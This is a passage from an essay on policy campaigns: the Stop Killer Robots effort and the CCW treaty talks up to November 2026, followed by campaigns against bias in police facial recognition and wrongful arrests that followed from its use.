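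Films had already made killer robots familiar, and news stories about the campaign routinely carried a picture of the Terminator. Wareham credits Williams with coining the name "killer robots", although *Newsweek* had used it in a headline in 1984 and Sparrow had used it as the title of a philosophy article in 2007. The images help to explain why the campaign became famous so quickly, but not why it began. The Terminator was already well known in 2009, when the resemblance to science fiction was a reason for turning the issue down.

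### AI researchers join in

Most of the AI researchers who joined the campaign also did so after the large organizations had committed themselves. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), the prominent computer scientist Stuart Russell recalls receiving a puzzling email from Human Rights Watch in February 2013. The organization asked him to support the new campaign and warned that robots might mistake children with toy guns for fighters. Russell suggested starting with a professional rule that computer scientists should not design algorithms that can decide to kill people.

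By 2015 Russell was addressing diplomats at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Campaigners had been telling governments that the weapons might be 20 to 30 years away, but his colleagues in robotics thought they could build one in 18 months at most. He also came to think that emphasizing the risk of hitting the wrong targets was a strategic mistake, because better sensors can reduce that risk. American and British delegates were already arguing that automation would protect civilians by making attacks more precise.

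Russell preferred to appeal to governments' self-interest. An autonomous weapon could be a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive. A shipping container might hold a million of them, and because nobody has to supervise each one, a few people could release them all at once. That would make them weapons of mass destruction that small states and terrorists could afford. American scientists had made a similar case against biological weapons in 1966, and President Nixon renounced those weapons three years later. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked Russell's talk, but the Americans and the British did not. He suspects they wanted to keep their military lead.

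An open letter published in July 2015 called for a ban on autonomous weapons and drew signatures from 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, hosted this letter and another in 2017 from the heads of more than a hundred AI and robotics companies. In 2018 it organized a pledge never to help build lethal autonomous weapons. The signatories included Elon Musk and the founders of DeepMind, according to Fortune (2018). Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor and one of the organizers, told the Future of Life Institute (2018) that machines "do not have the ethics" to decide who lives and dies.

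*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) gives two reasons why governments and employers listened to these researchers. They were recognized experts on a new and confusing subject, and their skills were scarce, so they could threaten to withhold their work. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a joint centre with an arms company, and KAIST soon said it would not develop such weapons. Google employees forced a similar retreat over military work that year. But Belfield thought the lack of figures on humanitarian harm would limit how persuasive the experts could be. Computer scientists could only forecast harm, whereas surgeons had been able to count landmine injuries.

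The film *Slaughterbots* (2017), which Russell made with the institute's money, dramatized the forecast. An arms company's chief executive demonstrates a tiny killer drone on stage, and unknown attackers then use swarms of them against the US Congress and university students. The film had millions of views, and stills from it gradually replaced the Terminator in news stories, a modest success in framing. But at the CCW, Russia's ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction. Mind Matters (2018) quotes a more careful objection from Paul Scharre, who helped to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. He agreed that the technology existed but found the film's other premises "questionable" or "completely fanciful", including that governments would mass-produce such drones to kill crowds and that no defence would work.

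### Why the landmine template fits badly

The campaign took its main argument from earlier campaigns against weapons. It claimed that autonomous weapons, like landmines, could not distinguish civilians from soldiers and that states should therefore ban them outright. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, compared the campaign with those against landmines and blinding lasers and concluded that this approach suits autonomous weapons badly. Sauer is an ally of the campaign and a member of ICRAC.

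Campaigners built the bans on landmines and blinding lasers around the lost limbs and blindness those weapons cause. Autonomous weapons cause no distinctive injury, because almost any gun, missile or drone can be made autonomous, so a photograph of a victim would look like one of any other casualty.

Autonomous weapons are not a clear category. Autonomy is a function that a crew may switch on for one task and off for another, and an autonomous drone can look exactly like a remotely piloted one from outside. *When stigmatization does not work* (Solovyeva and Hynek, 2023) sorts weapons by how much of an attack the machine carries out alone and by whether it follows a fixed script or adapts to what it senses. A landmine kills with no human decision at the time, but it follows a purely mechanical script. Israel's Harpy drone circles for hours and picks its own targets, but those targets are radars.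 South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun does target people, but in a border zone that nobody may enter. Any definition broad enough to cover future weapons risks covering some of these, which armies have used for years. Some AI researchers have since tried a narrower category. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) deals only with autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions.

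The legal argument is also weaker than it was for landmines. Rosert and Sauer note that even opponents of autonomous weapons accept that armies could use some of them lawfully, for instance where no civilians are present. Machines may also become better than people at telling soldiers from civilians, which would undermine a campaign based on their inaccuracy. The name "killer robots" is short, alarming and popular with the press, but it makes the weapons sound as if they do not exist yet. This lets governments that oppose a treaty call the discussion premature. Similarly, diplomats in the 1970s treated blinding lasers as future weapons and turned to napalm instead.

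These differences are real, but Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that their comparison cannot show how much each one matters. They also compare the campaign only with two that succeeded. Including a failed campaign, such as the one against depleted uranium, would have helped show which weaknesses cause a campaign to fail.

Solovyeva and Hynek go further and argue that the alarm itself hurt the campaign. They use the term "over-securitization" to mean that campaigners made autonomous weapons look more urgent and more dangerous than an expert debate would support. As scientists, companies and officials joined in, the message became less consistent, and some experts began to select facts as activists do. Campaigners also linked the issue to weapons of mass destruction and, with the help of the press, to robots from films. Each addition frightened people more but made it less clear what the threat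 was, so governments found the demand easier to dismiss. Solovyeva and Hynek would prefer quieter talks among experts, aimed at the little that most states could accept.

The paper's examples show a muddled message, but they don't show that a calmer one would have persuaded the United States or Russia, which have military reasons to resist a treaty however its supporters describe the weapons. The paper also contrasts the campaign's first decade with earlier bans that it says took much less time. The difference depends on the starting date, since Sweden and Switzerland were already seeking a laser ban in 1986, nine years before governments adopted one.

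### Meaningful human control

Rosert and Sauer suggested three changes. The first was to emphasize human dignity over civilian casualties. They argue that a machine that kills by calculation treats a person as an object, however accurate it is and whether the target is a civilian or a soldier. Technical progress therefore wouldn't weaken this argument, though it might weaken one based on inaccuracy. But dignity gives treaty lawyers little to measure, and people who care mainly about the number of deaths may not see why it matters who or what made the decision.

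Their second suggestion deals with part of that problem. States would accept a duty to keep people in control of every weapon, rather than forbid one type. Article 36 had already supplied the phrase "meaningful human control", meaning that a person must do more than switch a system on or approve whatever it proposes. The idea goes with a practical definition of autonomy that first appeared in American military doctrine in 2012 and that the Red Cross and the campaign later adopted. The definition is based on whether a person intervenes in two steps of an attack, selecting the target and engaging it. In the campaign's 2021 wording, the danger is that the operator does not determine "specifically where, when or against what force is applied".

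With this approach, negotiators can ask what a drone's operator knew about the target, how large an area the drone was searching and for how long, instead of having to decide whether the drone is a robot. But nobody has settled how much knowledge or how short a time would make control meaningful. That vagueness is part of the phrase's appeal, because governments can support human control without committing to much, and most say they do. Existing law is not much help either. The general principle that armies must be able to control their weapons has some basis in custom, but it is weaker than the written rule against indiscriminate attacks. In a 2019 paper on what a treaty should contain, the campaign took up the idea of a positive duty of control alongside its demand for prohibitions.

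Rosert and Sauer's third suggestion was that campaigners press for majority votes in the CCW. They point out that it decides by consensus only out of tradition, since the convention does not strictly require it. They wanted campaigners to try this before taking the issue elsewhere, as the landmine campaign had done, because at the time only 30 states backed a ban and no influential government was leading them.

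The moral argument has had some success outside the campaign. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called machines that can take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant". Russell cites two less likely allies. In 2016 the chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems said that delegating the decision to kill was "fundamentally wrong", and in 2017 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US military, told Congress that it was not reasonable to put robots in charge of taking human life. Both men may have held these views before the campaign existed, though, and agreeing that a human should decide is much easier than agreeing to a treaty.

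### Digital dehumanisation

Since about 2021, Stop Killer Robots has presented autonomous weapons as an extreme case of a wider trend toward treating people as data. In the campaign's *Digital Dehumanisation*, its outreach manager, Isabelle Jones, wrote that such weapons would process people rather than see them, reducing them to data points that a machine matches against a pattern. She linked this to facial recognition and to predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. The campaign wants a treaty with three pillars, one of which would prohibit all systems that use sensors to target people. It also predicts that autonomous weapons will spread from war to policing and border control.

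This is close to the dignity argument that Rosert and Sauer recommended, although it may have come as much from the campaign's own members. It helps campaigners warn about harm that hasn't happened yet, because software has already misjudged real people and they can ask an audience to imagine the same software with a gun. It also gives groups that work on race, policing or privacy a reason to join. But the claim is broader and more debatable, since a government can accept that facial recognition treats some people unfairly and still believe that a well-tested missile system would not.

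### Why some people worried about extinction gave it low priority

Among those who fear that AI could cause a global catastrophe, the Future of Life Institute supported the campaign, but many others kept their distance. Effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, have been prominent in the debate on extinction risk. Soon after the 2017 letter, Kyle Bogosian argued on their main online forum that they should not spend any effort on stopping autonomous weapons.

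Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute answered three kinds of objection from sceptics in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020): that the weapons would do more good than harm, that nobody could stop them, and that the problem was less important than others and somebody else could deal with it. He replied to the third that governing much more powerful AI will require rival states to cooperate under military pressure, and that a treaty on autonomous weapons, which are unpopular, would let them practise early.

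He answered the first with a calculation, which assumed that replacing soldiers with robots would save 50,000 soldiers' lives in a war and that a nuclear war would kill a billion people. The robots would then cause more deaths than they prevented if they raised the chance of nuclear escalation by more than one in 20,000. Aguirre thought an increase was likely, because autonomous weapons on both sides would react to each other faster than people could intervene. He estimated that if they made nuclear war between major powers 10 percent more likely, the expected number of additional deaths would be between 500,000 and 150 million.

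A critic who commented on the article accepted the method but disputed the inputs. Wars between and within states were killing about 87,000 people a year, he calculated, so if automation cut that by a quarter, it would save some 650,000 lives over three decades, more than Aguirre's lowest estimate of the deaths these weapons would cause. He thought 10 percent was too pessimistic and doubted that swarms of tiny drones would work as weapons of mass destruction, since cheap ones could fly only about 100 metres. He also asked what the landmine treaty, which bans a simple kind of autonomous weapon, had taught anyone about governing advanced AI. Much of the disagreement is about how far these weapons would raise the risk of a great war, and neither side had good evidence on that.

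Other people in this community took the danger seriously but rejected the campaign's remedy. In 2022 Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* advised donors not to concentrate on a binding ban. It argued that large organizations were already covering the humanitarian side, and that too few people were studying how military AI might start or escalate a war between nuclear powers. It recommended research and confidence-building measures (modest steps, such as talks and voluntary rules, that make rivals' behaviour easier to predict), beginning with the states most likely to use the weapons.

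AI researchers outside this community had also paid little attention to military AI. According to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), academic concern had centred on cyberattacks, biological weapons, disinformation, fraud and rogue AI, although armies were already deploying AI-guided weapons. Founders Pledge later made military AI a priority for its grants. In *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, it suggested that officials might find the subject easier to act on than AI safety in general because it plainly concerns national security. When Founders Pledge looked back on its report four years later, autonomous weapons were in use and publicly debated, including in a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over letting AI kill without a human in the loop. Founders Pledge had meanwhile helped fund talks on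 AI between the United States and China, so some money from people worried about extinction reached the issue outside the campaign.

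## Why broad support has not produced an autonomous weapons treaty

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN within months of the campaign's launch in 2013 and are still doing so. In November 2026 the 128 members of the CCW met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Most wanted one, but the members agreed only to "elaborate" a document by 2028, without saying whether it would be legally binding.

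### Twelve years of expert talks

CCW members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to every member. In 2019 governments endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. A post on Duck of Minerva noted that three years later, the principles were still the only international agreement on the subject.

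In 2023 the members gave the group three years to work out "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The rule for its draft, stated at the top of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Any government could therefore withhold agreement on one paragraph until it got its way on another.

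The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings. The report includes a working description of an autonomous weapon, which the chair explained in a session that the United Nations transcribed by machine. The description is based on what a system "is capable of" doing, whatever its makers designed it for, so it is harder to evade than the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind. A weapon selects its own target if soldiers give it a category, such as tanks, and it decides which ones to hit, but not if they pick out a particular enemy formation and send the weapon against it.

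But governments did not all mean the same thing by accepting the report. Turkey told the same session that the word "must" in the text only restated duties each state already had, and that the passages on human control set no new legal standard. It also said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Later that month, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), the Washington Post reported that American and Russian negotiators had removed several safeguards from the draft.

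### Counting the supporters

When Rosert and Sauer published their advice to the campaign around 2020, 30 states backed a ban. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states, 66 of them CCW members. The campaign raised its figure again halfway through the November conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

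The 30 states wanted a prohibition, while the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating binding rules of some kind, so the apparent tripling partly reflects a broader criterion. The rise from 42 to more than 70 is better evidence of a real shift, because both figures count governments willing to negotiate from the group's text. The group's expiring mandate may partly explain that rise, since governments had to decide what should follow it.

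Support looks broader in the UN General Assembly, which passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a new resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee. The Assembly has 193 members and the CCW only 128, which accounts for part of the gap between 163 and 98. The rest is probably because Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so countries give up little by voting for them.

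### The November 2026 conference

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. A protocol is the CCW's term for a treaty on one subject attached to the main convention. In October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

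Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which lobbies for a treaty, has published the most detailed account of what followed. Much of the other commentary also comes from advocates. News agencies confirm the result and the main positions, but only people in the closed meetings can confirm who objected to which word.

In the week before the main conference, two smaller CCW meetings ended without adopting their agendas. The European Union, an observer, had been using its speaking time to condemn Russia's war in Ukraine. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day, and wanted the whole segment stopped if any member complained that they were being political. The United States was among the countries that objected. On 16 November Russia blocked the agenda of the main conference too. *‘You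 cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the other members got around this by negotiating informally, without the observers. On the same day the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

A clear majority supported Schialer's timetable early in the week. The wording then changed, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

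| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", then one without that presumption |
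| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The text on the screen at 2:00 no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to any negotiations. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30. Løvold also blames the United States in his headline and describes both countries weakening the text during the week, but he attributes specific refusals in the last few hours only to Russia. The United States clearly did not want a treaty, but nobody outside the room can tell whether it would have blocked one alone.

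Under the final mandate, the expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to the legal news service Jurist. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this "a significant step forward". The step is small, because the old mandate already covered elements of an instrument and the instrument's legal status is as open as before. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half empty. The Red Cross said it regretted the result.

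### How a consensus rule weakens a text

The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a proposal, and a text can be no stronger than the least willing member will accept. Under a two-thirds rule like the one in the Ottawa process, which produced the landmine treaty, 86 votes would be enough. If all of the campaign's 98 states were CCW members and voted for a treaty mandate, the mandate would pass comfortably under that rule.

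The deadline weakened the majority's position. Russia was content to have no treaty, so it had little to lose if the talks collapsed. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," Brazil's ambassador said in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Late on Friday night, giving up one more phrase seemed better to them than wasting the week, and Russia had no reason to stop asking for more concessions.

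A government can also use its procedural veto to pursue an unrelated dispute, as Russia did with the European Union. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the CCW began as an aspiration and gradually became a requirement for any action.

The consensus rule does not always prevent a ban. In 1995 the CCW adopted its protocol on blinding lasers by consensus, after the Pentagon had decided that it could do without them. Because any member can block a decision, the outcome depends largely on how much the most reluctant one values the weapon. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the CCW had passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The convention's only protocol since the laser ban, from 2003, deals with clearing explosives after a war.

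CCW protocols bind only the states that accept them, so Russia and the United States could have let the others write one and then declined to join. Their resistance suggests they expected a treaty to cause them trouble even if they stayed out, perhaps by stigmatizing the weapons or making allies reluctant to cooperate.

### The case against a treaty

Israel also opposed binding rules. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey resisted them as well. The positions of France and Germany were less clear. In October both had joined a 50-state call for a strict negotiating mandate, but at the conference France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany asked for an "international instrument" rather than a protocol.

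Opponents of a treaty most often argue that existing law is enough. Armies already have to distinguish civilians from soldiers and avoid excessive harm, whatever weapon they use, so a commander who releases a drone that cannot do this is breaking the law. The United States largely wants each state to impose its own controls on that basis, and Britain has said that the existing rules suffice. These rules do apply to autonomous weapons, but they do not settle how much control an operator must keep. Without an agreed standard, each army decides this for itself. Most of the governments in Geneva thought that the laws of war were written without considering automated targeting.

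Some states have also objected that countries cannot regulate a weapon before agreeing on what it is. The objection was reasonable in 2014, given how many existing weapons have some autonomous functions. The Duck of Minerva post argues that it later became a way to delay, because certain governments defined autonomy so strictly that no weapon could meet the definition for the foreseeable future. The provisional description that the expert group accepted in September 2026 weakens the objection, but the description may have given armies a new worry, because a test based on capability could cover equipment they already own.

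Sceptics of a ban also argue that machines may make fewer mistakes than frightened or tired soldiers, and they want more research before governments decide. American officials have said that thorough testing can ensure that the weapons work as intended and comply with the law. Machines may prove more accurate, but testing cannot easily reproduce an enemy who is trying to deceive them, and neither side has good figures from combat. The campaign's moral objections do not depend on the error rate. In the deadliest recent case in the debate, American forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, killing at least 175 people. That case does not show whether autonomous weapons would make fewer mistakes, because human staff had reviewed targeting data from an AI system.

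### What the war in Ukraine changed

For years opponents of a treaty could call the discussion premature, but that is much harder now. A UN report described what may have been the first autonomous attack, by a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya, though nobody has established that the drone was choosing its own targets. Fighters have since used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. In July 2026, Ukraine reported an AI-guided Russian drone for the first time, after one hit a propane tank at a Zaporizhzhia fuel station, according to a Guardian story cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). But "AI-assisted" and "AI-guided" can describe a drone that only steers itself towards a target a person has chosen. Even activists say that armies have used fully independent strikes only in selected instances, ABC News reported.

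The fighting gave treaty supporters a sense of urgency. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026, and in August he and the president of the Red Cross warned that the world was "nearing a moral red line". Pope Leo XIV joined the appeal. The number of states ready to negotiate rose over the same months, though the approaching conference could also explain the increase.

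The governments whose consent matters most also came to have more to lose from a ban. Russia is using drones on a large scale and has little reason to give up technology that might help those drones find targets. The United States announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command weeks before the conference. In 1995 campaigners against blinding lasers secured an agreement before any army depended on the weapon. The campaign against autonomous weapons had a similar opportunity in its early years, but most governments then thought the danger too remote to require a treaty. By the time the danger seemed close, some armies had begun to want the weapons.

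### Leaving the CCW

Several advocates now want to negotiate elsewhere. Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the negotiations that produced the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. Willing governments could set their own voting rules and write a stronger text, but one of them would have to host the talks and spend years recruiting others, as Canada did for landmines.

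Supporters could instead pursue a treaty through the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority and includes every UN member. They would not need to build a new institution. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, and the Assembly adopted the same text by vote a few days later. Critics would find it harder to dismiss an Assembly process as a club of like-minded states, but opponents could also take part in the negotiations and try to weaken the text.

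On either route, the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out. Such absences can greatly limit a treaty's effect. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban treaty, which 122 states adopted in 2017 after the Assembly had authorized the talks. The landmine treaty did better because the stigma it attached to mines restrained many of the armies outside it. That may be difficult to repeat, because autonomous weapons leave no distinctive injury and can look just like remotely piloted ones. An army outside the treaty could deny using them, and members would struggle to prove otherwise or even to verify one another's compliance.

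A treaty without the main producers could still define what human control requires in practice, influence what members buy, and affect joint operations with allies. The alternative is to wait for 2028, when the same countries will still have their vetoes. Løvold thinks states serious about the problem now have to leave. But the treaty's supporters made leaving harder to justify when they accepted the new mandate, because any hesitant government can say the CCW's work is not finished.

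### What the campaign changed

The campaign deserves considerable credit for getting autonomous weapons discussed. No government was pressing for talks when the large organizations took up the issue in 2012, and by the end of 2013 the CCW had a mandate to discuss it. Interest in military robots might eventually have brought the issue to the UN anyway, but probably not so soon, since armies were using them so little at the time.

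The campaign also changed how diplomats talk. Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control" has become "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in the expert group's debates. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that delegates were still disputing the new term's meaning in September 2025. Turkey's statement that such words create no new obligation is good evidence of the campaign's influence, since a government hostile to a treaty would not bother to limit the effect of a phrase it thought had none. But opponents have gained something too, because the group's formula no longer includes "meaningful", and "context-appropriate" leaves more to each army's judgement.

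The campaign's effect on national positions is real but hard to measure. Dozens of governments moved from listening to supporting negotiations, and the campaign supplied many of them with arguments and draft language. The Red Cross, the UN secretary-general and the spread of drones also encouraged this shift, so the campaign accounts for only part of it. There is much less evidence that the campaign has changed Russian or American policy. Both governments discuss human judgement in Geneva while keeping their freedom to build the weapons.

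## Algorithmic bias in facial recognition and automated decisions

Campaigners against algorithmic bias can often get what they want from a city council or a single judge, whereas campaigners against autonomous weapons have been asking for a treaty that any one of 128 governments can block. Existing law also partly supported campaigners against algorithmic bias from the start, since many countries already banned discrimination by race or sex in hiring, lending and public services, and large organizations already worked to enforce those bans.

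Advocates have had the most success against police use of facial recognition, which compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known faces. They have had less success against software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit, although such software probably affects far more people.

### From an audit to a civil rights cause

In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They collected 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, graded them by skin tone and ran them through software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The overall scores looked respectable, but the results for separate groups did not. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford project, gives these error rates, which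 are the worst for each group among the three products:

| | Darker skin | Lighter skin |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 35% | 7% |
| Men | 12% | Under 1% |

When a follow-up audit criticized Amazon's product in 2019, the company pointed out that guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to a name, which is what police do. That objection became less persuasive that December, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 face-matching algorithms. Many wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, though some of the most accurate showed very little difference.

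Buolamwini had already founded an advocacy group, the Algorithmic Justice League, and Gebru later became a leading proponent of the view that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI already does. But the cause grew mainly because a gatekeeper, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), was ready to take it up. The ACLU, which fights civil rights cases across the United States, had been campaigning since 2016 for local laws requiring police to get public approval before buying surveillance technology. In May 2018 it published records of Amazon selling facial recognition to police.

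Two months later the ACLU used Amazon's software to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. Nearly 40 percent of those 28 were people of colour, who held about 20 percent of the seats. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default 80 percent confidence threshold and that police should use a much stricter one. The ACLU was already campaigning about secrecy and surveillance when the audits gave it a second argument, about race, which probably helped to bring in racial justice groups such as Color of Change.

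### Bans before the first known victim

In May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to stop the police and other city departments from using facial recognition, the first such ban in an American city. The ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* lists 27 organizations that supported it, including the Coalition on Homelessness and the Tenth Amendment Center, which wants to limit federal power. Somerville, Oakland and Berkeley passed bans the same year, and Boston followed in June 2020.

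Companies held out longer. On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests against racist policing spread across the country. IBM announced on 8 June that it would no longer sell general-purpose facial recognition. On 10 June Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, a suspension it later extended indefinitely. Microsoft promised on 11 June not to sell facial recognition to police until the United States had a national law governing it.

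Floyd's murder had nothing to do with software, so the protests alone cannot explain why the companies gave up this product in particular. Campaigners had spent two years asking them to, so it was an obvious concession when the companies suddenly wanted to make one. This is close to what Kingdon meant by a policy window. The concession also lost them little business, because police bought mostly from specialist suppliers, which carried on selling.

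The first wrongful arrest publicly traced to facial recognition was reported on 24 June 2020, after the companies had acted and more than a year after San Francisco had. This order of events counts against the theory that campaigns need victims who can be named. Error rates and a long record of police discrimination were enough to persuade a few liberal cities, which had little to lose. San Francisco's police, for example, said they weren't using the technology.

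### Wrongful arrests

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* traces the arrest to a 2018 theft of several watches from a shop. Police sent a blurry still from the security video to the state police, whose software returned Williams's expired driving licence photograph as a possible match. Officers then showed a line-up containing that photograph to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the same video. A detective applied for a warrant without telling the magistrate how weak the evidence was.

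The line-up made the error worse, and this can happen in other cases. A wrong match from the software usually resembles the suspect, so a witness who sees that person among random faces is likely to choose them too. More accurate software does not remove the danger. If a program wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, police can still expect about ten innocent lookalikes from a search of ten million photographs.

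The ACLU sued Detroit on Williams's behalf in 2021. The city settled in June 2024 and agreed to pay him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). Detroit's police can still use the technology, but they must now find independent evidence before arresting anyone it has matched. The agreement also requires training and an audit of cases back to 2017. The ACLU's influence on policy is unusually easy to establish here because the city accepted these rules to end the ACLU's own lawsuit.

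The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reports that 15 people in the United States are known to have been wrongfully arrested after police used facial recognition. One was Robert Dillon, a crabber whom police accused of trying to lure a child in a city more than 300 miles from his home. Police did not tell the court that an employee had described the suspect as a regular customer. Nobody knows the true total, because police do not always disclose using the software. Nobody knows how many searches they run either, so an error rate cannot be calculated from the 15 cases.

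These cases have slightly shifted the campaign's focus away from race. The ACLU headed one early statement "Man Wrongfully Arrested Because Face Recognition Can't Tell Black People Apart". Its announcement of Dillon's lawsuit is mostly about unreliable technology and careless detectives, and mentions higher error rates for people of colour only near the end. Judges have taken up the complaint about careless police work. *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky refused in November 2026 to dismiss a case against a detective. He ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". A Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail is suing over a match by North Dakota police (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

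### What has lasted

Some of the early bans were later reversed or loosened. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributed the reversals to rising crime and more lobbying by developers. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using the technology without the legislature's permission, and a year later it allowed them to use it under certain conditions. New Orleans also reversed its ban in 2022. Lesli Harris, a council member who voted against the change, said that as a woman of colour she found it hard to support facial recognition because studies had shown it to be less accurate for people like her, KVIA reported.

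Police also got round the remaining limits on facial recognition. According to The Marshall Project (2025), officers in San Francisco and Austin asked neighbouring agencies to run searches for them. In New Orleans, a private camera network called Project NOLA scanned faces live and passed information to the police, which a local advocate told Michigan Public (2025) broke the city's ordinance. Police suspended their part in the arrangement shortly before the Washington Post revealed it in May 2025. The network's director was still tracking people that December, some of them on his own initiative.

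Rules that permit facial recognition under conditions have lasted better than bans. By the end of 2024, 15 states, including some conservative ones, limited police use in some way, according to Laperruque's *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2025). A year later, the Security Industry Association, a trade body, counted laws in 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions in its *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025). Its state count is probably lower because it included only laws that deal specifically with facial recognition.

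In 2026 immigration enforcement energized local campaigns. More than 60 residents came to a hearing in Milwaukee in February, where police admitted they had kept using facial recognition while drafting a policy on it. Holmes (2026), in *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it*, describes speakers who complained of racial error rates but worried at least as much about what federal agents might do with the data. Within a day the police chief banned the software, but only through his own directive, which lasts until the department finishes its policy. The oversight commission could not have imposed a ban because the state legislature had taken away its power to make police policy. In November San Diego's council dropped the city's surveillance cameras, according to McWhinney (2026), in *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*.

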